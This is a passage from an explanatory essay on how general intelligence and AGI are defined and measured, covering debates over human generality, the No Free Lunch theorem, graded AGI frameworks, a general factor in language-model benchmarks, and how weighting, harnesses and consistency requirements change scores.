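Even if Wang is right that the range of problems people can solve stays roughly the same, that range could be narrow. Much talk of AGI assumes it is wide enough to count as general. On a podcast in late 2025, LeCun called this generality an illusion. He said the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense" because it really means human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

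### Universal, general and human-level

People use "general" in three senses. A universal system could handle every computable task. A general system in the looser sense handles a wide range of tasks but not all. A human-level system handles the tasks people handle, about as well as they do.

The human-level standard is ambiguous because it could refer to what one person can do or to what people can do collectively, which is far more. One person can translate Finnish, another can audit a bank and a third can design a bridge, but hardly anyone can do all three. The standard also conflates breadth and level of ability. Musser separates them with the examples of the calculator, which is narrow but superhuman, and early language models, which were broad but weak. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

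Breadth and level of performance are separate but not fully independent. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) measure a system's breadth by the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard of performance. Raising the standard shrinks the range. For example, chess is within a club player's range if the standard is beating a beginner, but outside every person's range if the standard is beating the best computer.

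### The case that people are specialists

LeCun developed his argument with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper begins with evolution, which shaped people for the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, like walking, but easily do some things people find hard, like chess. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

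Goldfeder and colleagues then answer two claims for human generality. The first is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet computers play far better, and a program that strong is not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said on the podcast that people play worse than computers because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

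Chess is an odd example because it shows low skill more than a lack of breadth. Nobody's ancestors survived by playing chess, so if people could adapt only to what mattered in evolution, they would hardly be able to play. Hassabis used chess to argue the opposite, finding it amazing that people had invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which is a better example because most people can't do it. But some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though not nearly as well as a bat.

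The argument is stronger for important tasks that people do badly, such as finding patterns in data with thousands of variables. A definition of AGI that covered only what people can do would exclude such tasks. That is a good reason not to use people as the only standard, whether or not human intelligence is general.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject most existing definitions of AGI. They require a definition to describe something feasible, use "general" consistently, and provide a way to measure progress. They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because it covers every computable environment. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do, which they judge inconsistent because a definition limited to cognitive tasks that people can do is not general. They fault the definition in OpenAI's charter on measurement, because testing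 a system on economically valuable work would require an ever-growing set of tasks.

The charge of inconsistency depends on "general" meaning universal, which it usually doesn't. A general hospital, for example, can't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that the wording of a field's goal matters a great deal, since researchers who think people are general may try only to imitate them. But they also describe people as capable of doing or quickly learning "a wide range of incredible things", which is close to what many AGI researchers mean by general.

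### No Free Lunch

The charge of infeasibility relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In the version for learning, all learners have the same average score on unseen cases if the average weights every possible pattern equally.

A learner is given a box with four buttons, each of which either turns on a light or does nothing. It presses red and blue, and both turn on the light. It must then predict what green and yellow will do. An optimist predicts that both will work, and a contrarian predicts that neither will.

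| What the buttons do | Optimist's correct predictions | Contrarian's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 2 | 0 |
| Only green works | 1 | 1 |
| Only yellow works | 1 | 1 |
| Neither works | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of guessing would also get one prediction right on average. Having seen some red and blue doesn't help the learner, because for every box where a guess is right, there is another where it is wrong.

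Now suppose the boxes come from a factory where a box's buttons usually all work or all fail. In 70% of the boxes whose red and blue buttons work, the other two buttons also work, and each of the other three possibilities occurs in 10%. The optimist now gets 1.6 predictions right on average, and the contrarian gets 0.4. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to these boxes because the possibilities are no longer equally likely.

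The world is more like the factory. Objects fall the same way in every kitchen, and arithmetic is the same for an accountant and an astronomer, so a learner can apply much of what it learns on one task to the next. The theorem rules out a learner that is better than its rivals at all conceivable tasks, nearly all of which are patternless, but a learner could still do well at every task anybody has reason to care about. The theorem also doesn't undermine Legg and Hutter's definition, because that definition gives simple environments more weight.

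Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument, from limited resources, doesn't depend on equal weights. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it on those few. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity, which researchers call negative transfer. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. AlphaFold, built only for protein structures, is a good example of what specialisation can achieve.

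Only experiments can settle whether sharing or competition matters more, and the answer probably varies by task. Nine months after Goldfeder and colleagues wrote, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a general-purpose language model rather than a specialised theorem prover. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that some large models specialise internally by sending each input to a subset of their parameters. But a system that contains many specialists and can pick the right one is broad as a whole. Human breadth may also come from separable abilities, since Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

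### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. According to The Decoder, he complained that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards both brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. His sense of "general" is therefore close to the universal standard, except that it concerns what a system could learn in principle rather than how well it performs.

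Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains meet even this description, but argue that it would make no difference if they did. People have finite time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of a hundred yes-or-no facts must cover about 10^30 combinations. Most such rules follow no pattern, so stating one requires listing all the answers, and no brain could hold that list.

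No computer could hold it either, so the argument doesn't show that people are more specialised than other physical systems. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, including programs that learn, and nobody calls a laptop AGI for that reason. People can learn a remarkable number of different things in one lifetime with ordinary amounts of time and memory, and neither Hassabis nor his critics measure that.

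### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills. The system needn't be good at everything at once, so it can devote its resources to one task at a time. They consider world models and training on unlabelled data a promising route to SAI, but the definition requires neither.

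The paper proposing SAI describes it as most similar to Chollet's definition but, unlike him, does not call such intelligence general and rejects people as the benchmark. It argues that there is little reason to make human-level performance an intermediate goal, because a program that improves by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them.

But the No Free Lunch theorem is about learners, so it applies to SAI as much as to AGI. No system can adapt quickly to every conceivable task. Goldfeder and colleagues sensibly exclude useless tasks, but anyone who defines AGI can do the same. They also leave "utility" undefined, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates. Until someone chooses a definition, testers can't know which new skills to time, so SAI is not obviously easier to assess than the definitions it is meant to replace.

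SAI is best understood as a demanding version of AGI. Morris and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who described AGI as AI that can learn as wide a variety of tasks as a person can, instead of specialising in a few. A system with SAI would meet that description and go well beyond it. SAI competes with AGI more as a research plan than as a definition. A laboratory that adopted it would give less weight to scores on human exams, measure how fast its systems learned new skills, and build several kinds of system instead of one.

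### Grading breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance on six levels but hardly grade breadth at all. Level 0 is for things that are not AI. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. The next three levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill: a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

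The two columns for breadth are narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the team classed Deep Blue as exceptional and narrow, AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging and general. They put calculator software at level 0, regardless of how well it performs, because they don't count it as AI.

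A "competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, which is far more than an average person can do. The comparison for English writing is with adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the comparison for Finnish would be with people who know Finnish. Hardly anyone is as good as the typical skilled person at most of the things people can do, so it is difficult to see how any human being would qualify.

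Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system must do, whether any are required, and what proportion it must pass, though they expect that proportion to be very high but below 100%. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, existing benchmarks do not yet cover the full breadth of human cognition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the framework has no set procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks.

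Two columns are also too few for some purposes. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) put a "broad" column between the narrow and general ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, went further, because they wanted to forecast the effects of AI agents and thought it mattered *how* narrow or general an agent was. They proposed five levels above zero:

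| Level | What the agent can do | Their example | Closest column in Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo | Narrow |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | | Narrow |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 | General |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | | General |
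| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | | General |

The finer scale makes it clearer that people can grade either a trained system or the method that produced it. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, but its makers trained a separate network for each game, so the method belongs at G.2 and each network at G.1. Similarly, a system with SAI might be broad as a learner even if it was good at only one thing at a time.

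Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale still depends partly on level of performance. An agent has to master its tasks at G.1 and G.2, but only to operate successfully at G.3 and G.4, so a mediocre chess program has no obvious place. Applying G.4 also requires deciding how to divide human thought into domains and count them. G.5, which they call "fully general", stops at what people can do, the limit that Goldfeder and colleagues object to.

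### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

Anyone who counts domains also has to decide how much each one matters. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this decision part of the definition. An agent is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that specifies how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget that covers computing power, memory, data, time and tools. It also has to satisfy nine axioms, on matters such as breadth, transfer and robustness. The axiom for breadth is

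P(performance ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the distribution, *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the failure rate that the definition tolerates.

Suppose *δ* is 5%, and an agent passes every office task but can't fold laundry. The agent is broad enough if laundry makes up 2% of the tasks, but not if it makes up 10%. Majumdar's first theorem is that the verdict can change in this way, and Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the distribution of tasks.

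The proof is less impressive than the conclusion. Majumdar takes an agent that does better at one task than at another, then compares a distribution containing only the first task with one containing only the second. An agent that faces a single task isn't showing breadth in any ordinary sense. The proof also relies on choosing suitable pass marks. It doesn't check the axioms on transfer and tool use separately, though a careful example could probably fill that gap.

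Majumdar claims in the abstract that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI, but the theorem covers only changes larger than *δ*. An agent that never failed under the original distribution would still satisfy the breadth axiom after any change of up to 5%. The office agent, which fails 2% of the time, would still satisfy it unless the share of tasks it fails grew by more than three percentage points.

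Majumdar also proves that if people may choose any distribution over a finite list of tasks, an agent's guaranteed average performance equals its performance on its worst task. Majumdar infers from this that no such standard of AGI can be independent of the distribution. But an agent that passed every task on the list would pass under every distribution, so the verdict would depend only on the list, the budget and the pass mark. Majumdar sets such worst-case standards aside because adding one very hard task can reverse the verdict. This practical objection is fair, but it concerns which tasks are chosen, not how often they come up.

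Another of the paper's theorems is that no program can examine any agent's code and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a result related to the halting problem that applies to almost any question about what programs do, so the difficulty isn't specific to AGI. People can still test a particular system. Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors. It would be fairer to call them incomplete, since a forecaster can fix such a prediction by specifying the tasks and their proportions, for example by using the mix of paid work that people did at computers in 2025.

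Majumdar argues that people don't satisfy any formal standard of generality either, because they are adapted to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks. One example in the paper is large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines but which people often get wrong. But the budget in Majumdar's own definition includes tools, and a person with a pocket calculator can do large sums easily. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have such tools in comparisons with machines.

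## Measuring intelligence by degree

Under Majumdar's definition, an agent either satisfies the axioms for a given mix of tasks or doesn't. Most people who follow AI instead want to know whether this year's models are more intelligent than last year's, and by how much. They can ask that without deciding whether any model is an AGI.

These questions make sense only if intelligence comes in degrees. At a minimum, it must be possible to rank systems by intelligence. Saying how much more intelligent one system is than another also requires a unit. Because intelligence includes many abilities, the results of very different tests must be combined into one quantity.

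Two systems are easy to rank when one is at least as good as the other at every task and better at some. Usually each is better at some tasks, and Leike and Hutter's proof means that testing more widely doesn't help to rank them. Any complete ranking therefore depends on which tasks count and how much.

A percentage point on a benchmark rarely represents a fixed amount of ability. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, as listed by AGI Society, include 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line. These scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a command line, because each depends on how hard the benchmark's makers chose to make the questions. Even on a single benchmark, a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to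 95% removes half.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.00 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.48. Like the Celsius scale, the index has no meaningful zero, so these figures don't make Fable 5 8% more intelligent than GPT-5. The ranking is also uncertain when scores are close. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71, but Epoch AI gives a range of 158.95 to 164.88, which includes Fable 5's score. IQ also lacks a meaningful zero. A person with an IQ of 130 has scored higher than about 98% of the population, but isn't 30% more intelligent than the average person.

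### The positive manifold and *g*

Psychologists have an empirical reason for combining abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, a finding known as the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that the finding holds across populations, cultures and sets of tests.

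Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g*, lies behind the pattern. One common way to calculate it is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among people. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at the same positive level *r*, this total, the first component, accounts for a share of the variation equal to

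(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 67%, of the variance. If they didn't correlate at all, it would account for 33%, the same as any one test. For real tests taken by people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

Psychologists disagree about whether *g* causes performance on tests or only summarises it. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen proposed that it was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and others have identified it with a brain network linking the frontal and parietal lobes. Those who consider *g* a cause can point out that it predicts education, job performance and health. Independently constructed sets of tests also give values of *g* that correlate at more than 0.95, as one would expect if they all measured the same thing.

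Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability. Suppose that the mind has six independent processes and that each test draws on four of them:

| Test | Processes it draws on |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Vocabulary | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Puzzles | 5, 6, 1, 2 |

Each test draws on four processes and shares two of them with each of the other tests. If the processes vary equally among people and their effects add up, each pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and the first component again accounts for 67% of the variation. But no process contributes to all three tests, so a neuroscientist who searched the brain for a single process behind *g* would not find one.

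Abilities could also correlate because they help each other grow. Children who read well learn more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. On this view, which psychologists call mutualism, *g* develops gradually from abilities that may have started out independent.

Both accounts can explain why different sets of tests agree, since any large and varied selection of overlapping processes will give much the same total. They can also explain why *g* predicts success. A pupil's average mark predicts how she will do at university, although the average doesn't cause anything. The statistics show that *g* is an excellent summary of differences among people, but not whether it is more than a summary.

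Whichever side is right, *g* describes how scores vary across a population, not how able its members are. If everyone had the same high scores, there would be no variation and so no *g* to find. A population of weak machines could have a perfect *g* if the machines that did better on one test also did better on all the others. So a strong general factor among AI models would not by itself be evidence that any of them had general intelligence in the sense of breadth.

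### A general factor in language models

Researchers can apply the same method to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they found a positive manifold and one factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence because it resembled crystallised intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

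The factor is almost exactly as large as the one in the table of six processes, where nothing was common to all the tests, so its cause can't be inferred from its size. Language models share a basic design and learn from overlapping text, and either similarity could make their scores rise and fall together.

Krakauer's own study is much smaller but follows models through time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the scores were missing. All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the main analysis, he used the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

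Release dates inflate that figure because models from 2025 are better than models from 2023 at nearly everything. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among pupils aged five to sixteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance, and every correlation was still positive.

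The correction shows that a model's release date isn't the whole explanation, but it can't remove all other such influences. Two models released in the same month may differ greatly in size and training budget, and a larger budget tends to raise every score. The budget would then be a common cause of the scores without being an ability of the model.

Krakauer's title refers to changes in the factor over time. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

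| Period | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak of 92% to all the laboratories then following the same approach, larger networks and more data, which improved every ability together. They later diverged, and some produced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, which separates searching deeply for an answer from recalling a wide range of knowledge.

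The samples are too small to support the last step. To find out what chance alone would produce, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such results more often, and Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few even to run the test. The 64% figure is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none at all.

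Krakauer has somewhat better evidence of divergence from the five benchmarks, where the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period but 77% in the third. He attributes the drop to real divergence because models released within six months of each other have had little time for a shared upward trend. But the second period lasted thirteen months, and models improved a great deal in that time, so a shared trend could have raised the 92% figure. Each period also included only seven models. A separate test did detect a break in early 2024, though he warns that it can't fully distinguish a change of structure from a trend.

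Krakauer also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs. When he subtracted it from the scores, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he concluded that improving one ability weakens another. The subtraction itself could have produced most of this result. If a pupil is above her own average in some subjects, she has to be below it in others, even if studying history never harmed her chemistry. For the same reason, with five benchmarks that count about equally, the average remaining correlation has to be about −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

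Some pairs stayed positively correlated. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level were also unusually good at graduate-level science, and the same was true of school arithmetic and programming. This suggests some real structure beneath the general factor, as there is in human abilities.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*g* alone isn't enough to score a single system, because a model's position on *g* depends on which other models it is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system with a fixed standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system that matches such an adult on all the paper's tasks scores 100%, which the paper counts as AGI.

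Their tasks come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten broad abilities worth ten points each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
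|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing memories because they cannot keep learning from new experience, for example by remembering a story or a user's corrections from one session to the next. They also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, which is part of retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the models have a "jagged" profile, with strong knowledge and weak basic mechanisms.

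In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best-known score of this kind is therefore for a model from the summer of 2025, and it does not measure the current distance to AGI. Anyone can test a newer model, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and a person can check the results by hand.

One advantage of using a psychological theory is that psychologists settled on the broad abilities before anyone wanted to test language models, so a company can't quietly drop the ones its product lacks. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the origin of the theory from later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and weight them, which the theory doesn't settle. The theory also describes how abilities vary among people, nearly all of whom can store memories,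 see and hear. No person has GPT-5's profile, because a child who couldn't store memories would never learn to read.

The ten-point limit also means that a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already had full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they want to compare a system with one educated adult, not with the combined expertise of humanity. Their score measures how much of an ordinary person's range a system covers, so people who care about the most a system can achieve need another measure.

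### Compensability

Adding up points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A measure's compensability is the degree to which it allows this. Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 on each of ten abilities, while another scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four. Both average 60, even though the second fails completely at four abilities.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, separates the two systems. The even system still gets 60, but the uneven one gets 0 because a single zero makes the product zero.

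Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average of the ordinary kind overstates how general a system is. He compares intelligence to an engineered system whose weakest part limits the whole, and uses a family of averages that includes both kinds:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean. A system with just two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, would get 50, 30 and 18 under these three settings. Lowering *p* further would bring the result ever closer to 10, the weaker score.

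Fourati doesn't choose one value of *p*. His overall score is the average of all the results between *p* = 1 and *p* = −1. He started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current figure:

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly 0, because it scored 0 for storing memories. It is 16 because Fourati replaced every zero with one millionth so that the formula would still work. He suggests interpreting this constant as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no real test is that sensitive. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the overall score about 36.

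Fourati's score also depends heavily on the weakest ability. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but his formula would more than double the overall score, to about 56. He would say the increase is justified because removing a bottleneck can improve everything that depends on it. That is plausible for memory, but the formula is right only if it is true of all ten abilities.

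A profoundly deaf mathematician would score 0 for auditory processing, and so 0 on the geometric mean, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Fourati cites research linking extreme imbalance among human abilities to impairment. But whether a gap matters depends on what else relies on the missing ability and whether there is another way to do the same work, as when the deaf mathematician reads instead of listening.

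Fourati offers some outside support for the figure of 24. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and both scores are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Easier puzzles would have produced higher scores, closer to the ordinary average of 58.

Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average still holds despite these problems. A total of 58 does not show whether a system is mediocre at everything or missing several abilities entirely, and a developer would need to know which. The full profile of ten scores shows this without any formula. Fourati himself says that no single number can capture general intelligence, and he recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside stricter ones.

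### Equal and unequal weights

Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights, though they may look neutral, amount to a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, and he doubts that it could be generally intelligent however fast it was.

He proposes weighting each ability mainly by how closely it correlates with *g* in people, with adjustments for which abilities depend on others. In his illustration, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Storing long-term memories gets 7%, less than under equal weights, although GPT-5's complete lack of this ability prompted Reynolds's complaint. With these weights, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to about 64, and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30.

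Reynolds calls the weights provisional and wants researchers to replace them after experiments that weaken one ability of an AI system and measure the effect on the others. Correlations between human abilities are a limited guide. People differ in how well they store memories, but hardly anyone in the samples can't store them at all, so the correlations provide little evidence of what happens when that ability is missing.

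After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but his IQ remained normal. Reynolds could fairly answer that Molaison had built up his other abilities while his memory still worked, but GPT-5 likewise acquired its knowledge and skills during training, before it lost the ability to learn. Molaison's case suggests that a mind needs to store memories to develop, but can keep much of its intelligence after losing that ability.

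No choice of weights can make an ability indispensable. Even if memory storage counted for 40%, a system without any could still score 60%. Reynolds's complaint about memory amounts to an objection to letting strong abilities make up for weak ones, and meeting it would require a measure like Fourati's or a minimum score for the most important abilities.

Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session. He thinks of intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress, much as shared ancestry and interbreeding hold together the traits of a species. A test should therefore include delays and changed conditions.

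One of Reynolds's proposed measures compares a system's profile before and after such a change. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ten scores, the measure is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. This depends only on the profile's shape, so if every score fell by half, *r* would still be 1 and the system would appear perfectly stable. Testers would therefore also have to report the scores themselves. Reynolds also proposes measures of how well a system retains what it has learnt and how far it corrects its own mistakes.

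### One model, several scores

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 is a real example of how much the conditions of a test can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tried both with different settings for how much the model reasons. These are some of the results, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

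| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Cost, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The harness made far more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra did better and cost less in the provider's harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

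In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from preserving its reasoning and condensing its conversations. News coverage of Astra nevertheless compared its 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness and admitted that it had published the same comparison itself. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

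There is a good case for using the provider's harness when comparing models with people. Someone playing an unfamiliar game remembers her earlier thoughts, and it would be odd to test her by erasing everything except her notes after each move. Krakauer similarly compares a test that excludes tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models, because each then plays under the same conditions, and it expects a future AGI to succeed in that harness. It now publishes results from both harnesses.

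ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learnt to solve the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and took as its baseline the median number of moves among those who completed each level. But in the provider's harness, at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, at least for small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize says the result is not proof of AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

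Scores can also depend on how often a model has to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models tried each question repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%.

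Some of the fall is arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The results also exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. But 73% of the mistakes were in visual perception, where additional reasoning helped much less than it did with text, which points to a specific weakness.

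The gaps between the models also differ greatly between the two scoring methods. Kelly and colleagues highlight twelve models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All twelve score between 98.5% and 100% when they get credit for succeeding at least once in several tries, but their scores range from 18.6% to 92.4% when they have to succeed every time. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard any number of failed attempts, whereas a company that uses a model to read invoices may never notice the ones it misreads, so the mathematician and the company could reasonably rank the same models in different orders.

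## The mirror test as a yes-or-no measure

A benchmark that gives credit only for being right every time reduces a score to pass or fail. Some tests have only those two results to begin with. The best known in psychology is the mirror test, or mark test, which an animal passes if it uses its reflection to find a mark on its own body. Since 1970 many researchers have treated a pass as evidence of self-awareness, and some also as evidence of intelligence. Researchers have reported passes by apes, elephants, magpies and a small reef fish, and journalists have reported one by a robot.

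### Gallup's experiment

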